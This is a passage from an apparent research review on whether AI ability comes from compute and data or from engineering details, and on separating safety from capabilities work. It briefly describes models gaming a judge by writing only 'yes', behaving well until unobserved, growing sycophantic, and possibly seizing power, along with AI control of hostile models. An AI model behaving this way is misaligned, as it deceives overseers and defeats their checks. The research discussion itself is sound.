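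Mertens and colleagues do allow developers to differ, but their data do not yield a firm rate either. Their shared gain of 7.5× over roughly 20 months, from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, is about 3.5× a year. With the coefficients for the major developers' larger models, the rate is about 11× a year. In the full sample, all the measured progress came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. Shared progress seems unlikely to have stopped in mid-2024, so the method may be dividing progress wrongly between date, developer and compute.

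The larger estimates are also hard to believe when compounded over several years. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should use compute a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, although both are transformers and their algorithms do not look that different. Better data probably explains part of the gap, and changes that help more at larger scale, such as those Gundlach and colleagues identified, may explain another part.

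*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could speed itself up without more compute. One input is the yearly rate of efficiency improvement, which was based on four estimates. These ranged from 1.09× a year, for architectural changes whose benefit does not depend on scale, to 3.2× a year, for the falling cost of running models on a set of science questions. Uncertainty about this rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the model's result, more than all its other inputs combined.

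Even the low estimates of how fast methods improve are a problem for long-term forecasts based only on total parameters, compute and data. At 3× a year, a developer using five-year-old methods would need about 240 times as much compute to match one using current methods. These totals can forecast progress over such periods only if the date is added as an input, and the date then stands in for all the engineering done in between.

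### GPT-5 and the open models

Ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came out later and was more capable. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4, a model with similar performance that xAI released a month earlier.

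These are estimates by outsiders. A single pair of models is also a poor measure of progress. The comparison with Grok 4 implies a fivefold saving in one month, which would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year, and it may only mean that xAI's run was inefficient. But the general pattern does not depend on one pair. Epoch AI observes that abilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Reinforcement learning probably also contributed, because it was still adding a lot of ability for a small share of total compute.

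OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did substantially better on MMLU. So here too, something other than compute must explain the whole difference.

The most useful evidence for the replication reading is how quickly open models, whose parameters anyone can download, catch up with the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag was about four months. Outsiders can therefore reach a given level of performance soon after the leaders do, even though the leaders keep most of their methods private.

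The short lag does not show that equal inputs give equal models, because an open developer may match a closed model by using more compute or by training on the closed model's outputs, and also has the advantage of knowing the result is possible. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, apparently with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising if methods improve several-fold a year, especially with a good deal of distillation. If total inputs alone decided the outcome, DeepSeek should have stayed behind. The lag does suggest that any secrets the leaders have put them months rather than years ahead. If methods improve 10× a year, four months of progress is equivalent to about 2.2 times the compute, and at 3× a year to about 1.4 times. A rival could make up either with a somewhat larger budget, at least on the abilities that benchmarks measure.

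### Whether compute also buys the details

A defender of the commodity assumption could argue that compute explains most of this evidence too. Developers find out which data, optimizers and architectures work by running experiments, which take compute, so a company with a large enough cluster can also acquire engineering knowledge. On this view, the apparent difference in skill between two developers comes mostly from compute that one of them used before the final training run.

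Some discoveries require large experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Training on human ratings and training models to reason might have been a waste of time with a network as weak as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of them. Tadepalli cites figures by Ho and Whitfill in which compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, and spending on it grows 3.7-fold a year. By comparison, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year.

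The reply also holds only if compute can replace good researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. They are complements when σ is below 1, and a shortage of either holds back the work.

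For years nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI saying so, and discusses evidence from manufacturing instead. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

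Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers, and got opposite answers from two measures of compute. When they measured compute in arithmetic operations, σ was 2.58, so compute and researchers were strong substitutes. Operations had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had responded by shifting spending towards compute. But a company that builds larger models also needs larger experiments to test its ideas. When they measured compute by the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, σ was −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments perfect complements. The price of an experiment of that size had risen faster than wages, and companies had still devoted a growing share of their spending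 to compute.

The data are not good enough to choose between the two estimates. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and it puts training compute on both sides of the regression. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements.

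The defender's reply has a problem whether compute and researchers are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, a company cannot buy good methods with compute alone. If they are substitutes, compute can replace researchers, which helps the commodity assumption, but researchers can also replace compute, so a small, skilled team could find the same methods with fewer experiments.

If experiment compute were the main source of good methods, the developers of the largest models, who presumably run the most experiments, should also be the most efficient. Mertens and colleagues instead estimated that developers whose models were ten times larger had an efficiency multiplier about 6.6 points lower, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out there being no relationship. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the size of a company's models is a poor measure of its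 experiments and distillation inflates the efficiency of small models.

Accepting the reply would also change the assumption. It was appealing because an outsider could judge a model from three numbers about its training run. If the relevant total includes every earlier experiment, the outsider needs to know the developer's whole research history and what it learned from other people's published experiments. And whenever a developer did unexpectedly well, a defender of the assumption could say that it must have run more experiments, which no outsider could check. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models among the main unknowns, and ask AI companies to publish it. With those figures, researchers could test whether the compute used for experiments explains the differences between developers that the size of their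 training runs does not.

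## Arguments about separating safety work from capabilities work

Whether ability comes from purchased inputs or from engineering knowledge also matters to people who study the dangers of AI. Capabilities work is research meant to make systems more able, while safety work is meant to make them behave as intended or to limit the harm they do. Alignment is the part of safety work that tries to give a system the right goals. A safety researcher who learns how networks function may also show others how to build stronger ones. Researchers call this side effect a capabilities externality, and the commodity assumption seems to imply that it should be small.

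### What follows if totals decide, and if details do

If totals decide, the argument for separating the two kinds of work goes like this:

1. A model's ability depends almost entirely on its total parameters, compute and data.
2. Developers increase those totals by spending money.
3. Knowing how a network works does not increase them.
4. Safety researchers can therefore study networks, and publish what they find, without adding much ability.

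The third step is the weakest. A company whose models behave well can sell more of them and spend the income on bigger clusters, so safety work can raise the totals indirectly. The moderate version of the assumption also allows for better methods, as long as a rival can match them with a modest amount of extra compute. Suppose a safety project happened to produce a method equivalent to 1.36 times the compute, as in the earlier example of a 5% better coefficient. That would be a little over three months of ordinary progress if methods already improve threefold a year, or about seven weeks if they improve tenfold.

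Easy separation would also have a downside. If progress depends mostly on buying compute and data, capabilities will keep growing as fast as companies can raise money, whether or not safety research keeps up.

If details decide, the argument leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. A model's ability depends heavily on how its developers design and train it.
2. Steering a model reliably requires a detailed understanding of how it works.
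3. Anyone with that understanding can also see what works badly and fix it.
4. Research on steering models therefore makes them more able as well.

This argument depends on the same details mattering for both ability and steering. Most of the gains described in earlier sections came from knowing how to train a network, such as which text to keep or how fast to change the weights. Li and colleagues found their best text filter by training models on competing datasets, without needing to know what those models computed. Steering a model may depend on knowing what it computes. The two kinds of knowledge sometimes overlap. Chen and colleagues' boundary operator, for example, addressed a problem inside the network, where late layers had little effect.

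The commodity assumption does not by itself settle whether safety work can be separated from capabilities work. Engineering details could matter a great deal for models' abilities while safety researchers study different details. Parameters, compute and data could also explain most of the difference between models while safety research supplies a large share of the remaining improvements.

### Soares's argument

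In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), the essay that prompted the exchange about commodity inputs, Nate Soares argues that safety work and capabilities work are intertwined. He thinks engineers today build and train networks without learning much about how they work, and he expects this to remain the fastest path to more powerful systems.

Soares's argument begins with his expectation that researchers who look inside a language model will find a mess. Complicated things often seem orderly only from a distance, and a program that runs smoothly may depend on decades of hacks and coincidences. He also expects a model trained towards a target to care about things that happened to go along with the target during training, rather than the target itself. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for ice cream.

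To give such a tangled system the right goals, researchers would have to find out what it is doing and untangle it. Tangled systems are also inefficient and make mistakes, so the same work would make the system more capable by helping it reach correct conclusions more quickly and reliably.

Soares guesses that the gains in ability would come first, because it is easier to notice that a design is hindering its own performance than to work out what a system is pursuing. Interpretability research, which tries to read a network's internal computations, would therefore reveal flaws in the architecture before it revealed bad goals. He also expects AI research assistants to be able to help with capabilities long before they can help with alignment. He makes an exception for an AI that is already correcting its own flaws. Researchers might find little to improve in such a system and still see that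 its goals were wrong, but he thinks it would be too late by then.

His other two obstacles explain why he does not expect careful regulation to solve the problem. Without a mature science, officials cannot tell a real solution from one that only sounds plausible. One company will say that its model rarely uses bad language, another that its model failed a test of deception, and officials will have no theory for judging either claim. Even a good theory has to work the first time it matters. A town could make a man its mock dictator and watch how he behaves, but this would not show what he would do with a real army. An AI that could take power would likewise face a situation that no laboratory test had reproduced.

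Soares concludes that the world should stop developing these systems and look for another route, such as uploading human minds to computers. He does not think a pause to give alignment researchers more time would be enough. His fallback is to make AI a science again, provided someone can prevent people from using that science to cause a catastrophe before researchers solve alignment.

### Whether his premises conflict

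Two of Soares's claims seem to conflict. He says that the fastest way to build powerful systems teaches people little about how they work, and that understanding these systems leads quickly to more powerful ones. But if understanding improves capabilities so much, companies that want better models should be investing heavily in it, and the fastest way to build powerful systems would involve understanding them.

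The best repair to the argument is to say that understanding contributes little to progress today but could contribute a lot later. It may be slow and expensive to acquire but valuable once acquired, so a company deciding how to spend its next million dollars would be right to buy chips, even though a finished theory of how networks think would be worth far more. On this reading, Soares's claim that ability comes "sooner" means that understanding would produce more capable models before better-aimed ones, not that it would produce them faster than scaling would.

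The repair makes the argument consistent but harder to support. Nobody has the mature theory, so today's progress is weak evidence about how such a theory would affect capabilities. Under the repaired argument, partial understanding could also be fairly harmless for some time, which would leave more room for safety research than Soares's conclusion does.

If buying more compute and data will eventually be enough to produce dangerous systems, insights from safety research can only bring the date forward. They matter most if governments restrict training compute, because better methods are then the main way left to increase ability. Soares's argument is therefore strongest under the kind of restriction he would like to see. He writes that if governments managed to halt capabilities progress, people would still have to study existing systems without using what they learned to build a dangerous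 one.

### The reply that builders do study the details

In a comment on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, jdp argued that building networks and understanding them are related. In jdp's view, a science of these systems is developing as people who train models run into failures, work out their causes and look for remedies.

One of jdp's examples comes from training a language model with a second model as its judge. The judge answered a yes-or-no question about each piece of text. But a judge that has just read the word "yes" is more likely to answer "yes", so the model in training became more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, and finally wrote only "yes".

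Developers normally prevent this sort of collapse by penalizing a model for drifting too far from the original. The penalty failed here because the original model also assigns a high probability to repetition, such as a sixth yes after five in a row. The usual remedy is to stop training early, but jdp ranked this as the worst of four, since the model has already learned some of the bad behaviour by then. Averaging the model's weights with those of the original ranked somewhat higher. Next came measuring drift by comparing the meanings of the two models' outputs, so that the original is never given the repetitive text. jdp's top-ranked remedy rewards the steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, which makes a shortcut to the final reward less useful.

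This is one person's informal account, but it shows how someone can learn to steer a model by training it and watching it fail. It also fits Soares's view better than jdp may have intended, because a training method that avoids collapse is useful to anyone who wants a more capable model. The example does help jdp on whether current engineering produces any understanding. Its main limitation is that the failure was obvious, while Soares is more concerned about a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do otherwise.

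The two also disagree about how fragile networks are. jdp considers them fairly robust because when researchers disable part of a network, later parts often correct the resulting errors. jdp thinks the central question is how far people can trust a complex system they cannot analyse piece by piece. Another participant answered that humans can trust one another without such an analysis because they have seen how people behave in power, but nobody has seen how AI behaves in power.

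### What the Wright brothers worked on first

Both sides of this dispute have used the history of the aeroplane. One side argues that the Wright brothers succeeded because they worked on control before power, so AI developers should learn to steer their systems before making them stronger. *If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?* describes the brothers this way, saying that they wanted to avoid dying as the glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had and decided that control was the key problem. jdp called a similar account "very revisionist". According to jdp, the brothers kept improving their gliders, found that much of the published data was wrong, built a wind tunnel to collect their own, and solved control once they had a good enough glider.

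The brothers' statements support the control-first version more than jdp allows. Wilbur gave the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright 1901) to engineers in Chicago. He divided the problem into wings, power, and balancing and steering, and thought others had made good progress on wings and power. He said that once someone had solved balancing and steering, the age of flying machines would have arrived, "for all other difficulties are of minor importance". He gave this lecture before the wind-tunnel tests the following winter.

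The brothers had reached this view even earlier. According to *The Wright Brothers' 1900 Kite and Glider Experiments*, they concluded from their reading in 1899 that earlier attempts had failed because pilots could not balance and control their machines. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* says Wilbur found a workable solution in July of that year, which was to twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The brothers tested this on a kite, and in an account quoted in *The Wright Story*, they said it had "demonstrated the efficiency of our system of control". They decided to build a machine that could carry a person only after this test.

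The next two years fit jdp's account better. The 1900 glider responded well to its controls but had too little lift. According to the published tables, a wind of about 21 miles an hour should have held it up with the wings tilted at 3 degrees, but with a man aboard it needed about 25 miles an hour and nearly 20 degrees. Wright had hoped to practise for hours, but the season's gliding came to about two minutes. Poor lift therefore limited how much the brothers could learn about control.

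The Wright brothers nearly doubled their glider's wing area for 1901, but the new glider still performed worse than they had calculated. They flew it as a kite to make their own estimate of the Smeaton coefficient, a constant that all the published data relied on, according to NASA. That winter they tested more than 200 wing shapes in their wind tunnel. The 1902 glider had better wings and a movable rudder, which corrected a tendency to swing the wrong way when the wings twisted. By the end of the year they had made over a thousand glides and had not yet fitted an engine.

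The Wright brothers put control first from the start, but they could not finish the work on it without improving the wings, so neither version is quite right. They left power for later. Two of their predecessors had started with power instead. Hiram Maxim fitted a four-ton machine with two 180-horsepower steam engines, and in 1894 it rose a few inches from its rails and crashed. Clément Ader's steam-powered aircraft had hopped 185 feet in 1890, about eight inches above the ground. The National Park Service judges that neither man did much for aviation, because both had given so little thought to control.

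The history shows that research on control can require a reasonably capable machine and can also improve that machine. This counts against strictly separating safety work from capabilities work, and jdp and Soares agree on that point. The history also shows that inventors can leave the most dangerous component until last and do much of their testing on kites and in wind tunnels, where a failure injures nobody.

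But an aircraft that nobody can control crashes, so Maxim and Ader gained little from power alone. A company, by contrast, might profit for years from a capable model with subtly wrong goals, because the model would seem to work. A glider also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, which may not be true of an AI. jdp's own comment gives another reason for caution, which is that experience tends to correct an AI's mistakes about the physical world, but there may be nothing in its surroundings to correct its mistakes about human values. Testing in the wind exposed the Wrights' errors about both lift and control.

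A different objection to the comparison, from one of Soares's defenders, was that people understand flight far better than the brain, and that someone could invent a useful device that connects to the brain without learning how the brain thinks. The defender thought present-day knowledge of language models was closer to knowledge of the brain. That seems fair for what a trained model computes, though developers know much more about how to train one.

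### Choosing safety problems with few side effects

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside took a more optimistic view in their 2022 series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They wanted safety research to use the methods that had worked elsewhere in machine learning, mostly experiments and clear measurements rather than mathematical theory. They also wanted it to avoid capabilities externalities, arguing that safety research that makes models stronger would become more harmful as more people took it up.

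Their position does not rest on the commodity assumption, because they think ideas can change both the slope and the height of a scaling curve. One of their examples is the use of transformers on images, which took far too much compute until researchers at Google thought of cutting each image into patches. They accept that details matter for capabilities but still believe that researchers can keep much of safety work separate. They consider it unlikely that human ingenuity will come to matter less and that reducing risk will depend mainly on how much compute, data and engineering companies assign to safety.

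Hendrycks and Woodside ask whether a method improves safety by more than a general gain in ability would. Better image classifiers, for example, also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images. If a method improves this detection without improving classification, they call it differential progress, and they ask anyone who claims such progress to measure the method's effects on both safety and general ability.

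The test can also divide a goal into parts. They divide truthfulness into having correct beliefs, expressing the right degree of confidence and reporting beliefs honestly, and count the first as a capability and the other two as safety. They are wary of training models on people's preferences between answers, because people prefer cleverer answers. They suggest teaching models about ethics instead, since general moral principles contain little information about how to carry out tasks.

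Even pure safety work could indirectly speed up the industry, because companies are more likely to release a system they believe is safe. Hendrycks and Woodside think this economic effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, and that worrying about it too much would rule out nearly all safety research.

This is a useful challenge to Soares, who thinks that most research with a chance of helping alignment will also increase ability. The disagreement is partly about which research could help. Hendrycks and Woodside want to reduce risk step by step with many imperfect safeguards, while Soares is looking for a way to aim a system much more capable than people. He would probably regard many of those safeguards as superficial. A drawback of Hendrycks and Woodside's rule is that it would discourage work that improves both safety and ability, even where the gain in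 safety is large and the gain in ability would have come soon anyway.

### Sorting research by its method

Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), he argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful descriptions of AI systems but confusing descriptions of research. Important discoveries tend to be useful in many ways that nobody foresees. Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that apply to all life. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. And most machine learning research, which Ngo calls applications research, belongs on neither side because it improves performance on narrow tasks.

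He proposes to classify research by its method. One question is whether it aims to improve a system's average performance or to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be rare and may occur mainly when the system expects nobody to notice. The other is whether it tries to make something work, to describe how a system behaves, or to explain the thinking that produces the behaviour. His examples, with short explanations added, are:

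| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Training on human ratings | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors |
| Science of behaviour | Study of optimizers | Helping people judge work they could not check alone | AI control, which limits the harm a hostile model could do |
| Science of cognition | Finding human concepts inside a network | Working out a network's internal mechanisms | Agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems |

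Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left of this table and alignment research as work near the bottom right. His clearest example of capabilities work is scaling, the activity closest to simply buying more resources. Studying optimizers is a science and increases understanding, but he does not count it as alignment research for that reason alone, because he expects it to produce mainly better optimizers. This partly answers the argument that details make the two kinds of work inseparable, because it distinguishes knowledge about training from knowledge about a network's cognition.

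The table does not identify which research is free of side effects. Ngo puts agent foundations in the bottom right corner, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, kept its research on agent foundations secret because it thought the results could advance capabilities. Ngo's definition may still help researchers decide where to put their effort, but someone deciding whether to publish a result would need a different guide.

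A later reviewer of *Defining alignment research* accepted most of this and proposed changes. The reviewer would ask whether research explains mechanisms or only records patterns, since researchers can look inside a network and still learn only that changing some setting raises the score. The reviewer would also ask whether a method works when even one failure would be unacceptable, and whether it accounts for people's confusion about what they want.

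The same review gives an argument for deep research that holds despite Soares's objection. Understanding mechanisms does help capabilities, but shallow trial and error is often enough to advance them, while it probably isn't enough to solve alignment. Alignment therefore needs deep research more than capabilities work does. This is a reason to fund deep research even if it also advances capabilities, though the capabilities gains might still come before the safety gains.

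Other people think the boundary is clear once the terms are clearly defined. In a discussion called *Alignment and capabilities*, one participant argued that a common definition of alignment makes the distinction fuzzy, and that many techniques meant to improve alignment also improve capabilities. Another replied that it is "not fuzzy at all" if alignment means only methods that keep working when an AI becomes much more capable than people and their organizations. By that standard, a technique that makes today's chatbots more obedient may not be alignment research. That definition is clear but hard to apply before such an AI exists.

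TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that many of these arguments are really about whether somebody is a good person for doing a certain job, and researchers have an obvious interest in the answer. People often defend a project by saying that it advances capabilities but advances alignment more. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observed that most of the ways a project might help alignment have not happened yet, so its supporters can conclude whatever they like, and they will usually want to conclude that their own work does more good than harm. Measuring a project's effects on both capabilities and safety, as Hendrycks and Woodside propose, would make this harder to do, at least for the kinds of safety that people already know how to measure.

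## Evidence on whether the two kinds of work come apart

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted anyone who claims progress on safety to measure the effect on general ability too. Hendrycks later helped build a way to do this in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether safety benchmarks rank models any differently from ability benchmarks. Safetywashing means presenting gains in ability as progress on safety.

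### Comparing safety scores with ability

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single weighted sum of the scores can capture most of the differences between them. The group found the weights with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and called the resulting sum the capabilities score. It accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models, and a similar sum accounted for 78% among 27 base models.

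They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. They reversed the scores on some benchmarks so that higher always meant safer. They also repeated the comparison with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the chat models.

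| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
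| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four benchmarks in the table correlate more closely with general ability than a typical pair of ability tests do with each other. Ren and colleagues judged that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured ability, so a company could raise its scores on these just by training a bigger model.

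One of Hendrycks and Woodside's suggestions was to teach models about ethics, because moral principles contain little information about how to do tasks. The ETHICS result fits poorly with this suggestion, since knowledge of ethics improved with general ability, as other knowledge does. Behaviour did not follow the same pattern, since the more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

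The correlation of −87.5% in the bottom row means that hazardous knowledge rose almost in step with ability, so larger training runs made models worse by this measure. Scale therefore improved some of what people call safety, worsened some of it and had little effect on the rest. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that further scaling will not solve.

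### What a correlation across models leaves open

A correlation across models does not show what a particular piece of research causes. The clearest example, from the same paper, concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the actual outcomes. It combines calibration error with a second quantity that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

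The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so an overconfident model can score better than a perfectly calibrated one. In the simplest version of the score, where lower is better, a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. A model that is always 99% confident but right only 90% of the time scores 0.098. Across language models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for Brier scores and 20.1% for calibration error alone.

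Ranking different models by Brier score therefore mostly ranks them by accuracy, which can mislead a study of calibration. But when a researcher tries two calibration methods on the same model, accuracy stays nearly constant, so a better Brier score probably does show better calibration.

Ren and colleagues know this, but reply that researchers rarely keep to such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. In image recognition, for example, early measures of robustness controlled for ability and later ones did not. This is a good argument about incentives, but it does not settle Soares's causal claim that learning to steer a model makes it more able. A low correlation does not settle it either, because a project on jailbreaks could still produce a more capable model as a side effect. The companies that train the largest models may also do more safety training, and a simple correlation cannot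 separate the effect of model size from that of safety training.

Later studies have mostly given more mixed results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy on R-Judge, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on the MMLU exam questions. The share of safe records they correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores. Whether R-Judge measures safety or ability thus depends on which number a developer reports. The benchmark's headline score is also flawed, because a program that calls every record unsafe scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

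Small samples are another problem. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a trade-off between recognizing safe records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their moderate correlations should be read with some caution, though those above 80% are unlikely to disappear in a larger sample.

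Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. Scores on ability benchmarks often correlated as strongly across groups as within them, which fits the idea of one general capabilities score. Scores on safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

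"Safety" therefore seems to be several traits rather than a single quantity that could rise or fall with ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports this with results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying trait explained 47% of the variation in the results, while three explained 77%. One of the three was a tendency to refuse, and models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. Safety work may be separable from capabilities work for some traits and not others, so the best evidence comes from individual lines of research.

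### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the most disputed case. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

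Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He had always expected simple versions of it to fail eventually, because people cannot judge the consequences of everything a powerful system does. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in how it might fail. He thought somebody had to build the basic version before others would work on better ones. Proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, need the same components.

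He did not think RLHF had mattered much commercially by then. He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable. He expected safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities, because they are a small fraction of the field and are not trying to speed it up. He also argued that holding back useful methods would only lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly.

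His main critic in the comments was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT launched. The critic thought RLHF was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and the two-year-old GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He gave more credit to the free chat interface and to the fact that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

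The available comparisons do not settle the matter. Christiano had seen only modest differences between two models OpenAI had released, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and a successor trained with RLHF. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was widely reported to be hostile to users in early 2023 and which an outsider guessed had been trained without RLHF. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. RLHF might also improve a model's average answers only slightly but its worst answers a lot, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares about the worst ones.

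The disagreement shrank when the two put numbers on it. The critic had been counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. In a note added later, Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but even the highest is under four months.

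Another commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if companies would not have, the researchers sped up capabilities. Christiano answered that making something happen earlier is an effect, and is the usual effect of research. He added that any harm from speeding up capabilities has to be weighed against the benefits.

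He also conceded that a better argument against his work was that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models at all. And he admitted that most of the methods he had hoped to build on top of RLHF did not work well on models as small as GPT-3. He had misjudged the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Some alignment research apparently had to wait for more capable models, much as the Wrights' work on control had to wait for better wings.

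On either account, RLHF affected capabilities mainly by helping to turn a model into a product whose success funded larger models. It added almost nothing to the parameters, compute and data of the model it was applied to. The case therefore supports the objection that safety work can raise these totals indirectly. It gives less support to Soares, who expected the gains to come from understanding what networks compute, because using RLHF didn't require that understanding.

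### From copied patterns to new architectures

Research on copying inside transformers more closely matches what Soares predicted. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which studies a mechanism that transformers learn. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" appears again, the induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely. Anthropic does this kind of research largely for safety reasons.

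Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state-space models, a rival to the transformer that reads text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. These models need little compute to run on long texts, but they were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, the group tested them on artificial sequences that could be completed only by recalling what had followed a token earlier, as an induction head does. The existing state-space models did badly, while attention solved the tests.

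The group then designed a layer called H3 that can store a token and compare it with later ones. It passed the tests and came close to a transformer on ordinary web text. A small hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than the transformer. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli and colleagues, 2023) came from the same line of work and introduced an architecture that replaces attention with long convolutions. Its designers again used small recall tests to choose between candidates. They reported that Hyena matched transformers on language with 20% less training compute, and that it ran about 100 times faster than attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens.

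This is a real externality, because people used findings about how one network works to diagnose and repair a weakness in a competing design. But the gain was modest. Saving 20% of the compute is a 1.25-fold improvement in efficiency, or less than three months of progress if methods improve threefold a year. Recall tests also existed before anyone had described induction heads, so the designers might have found the weakness without interpretability. The example shows that Soares's mechanism can operate, but not how large the effect would be if researchers understood networks far better.

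### Removing hazardous knowledge from the training text

The strongest evidence that safety can be improved separately comes from data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing text about a dangerous subject from a model's training data would keep the model from learning that subject. The group, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, was mainly concerned with open models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to undo its safeguards.

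Their filter first searches every document for terms from a list related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two such terms, about 92% of the collection, pass without further checks. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the compute used for training. For the strictest version, the group skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

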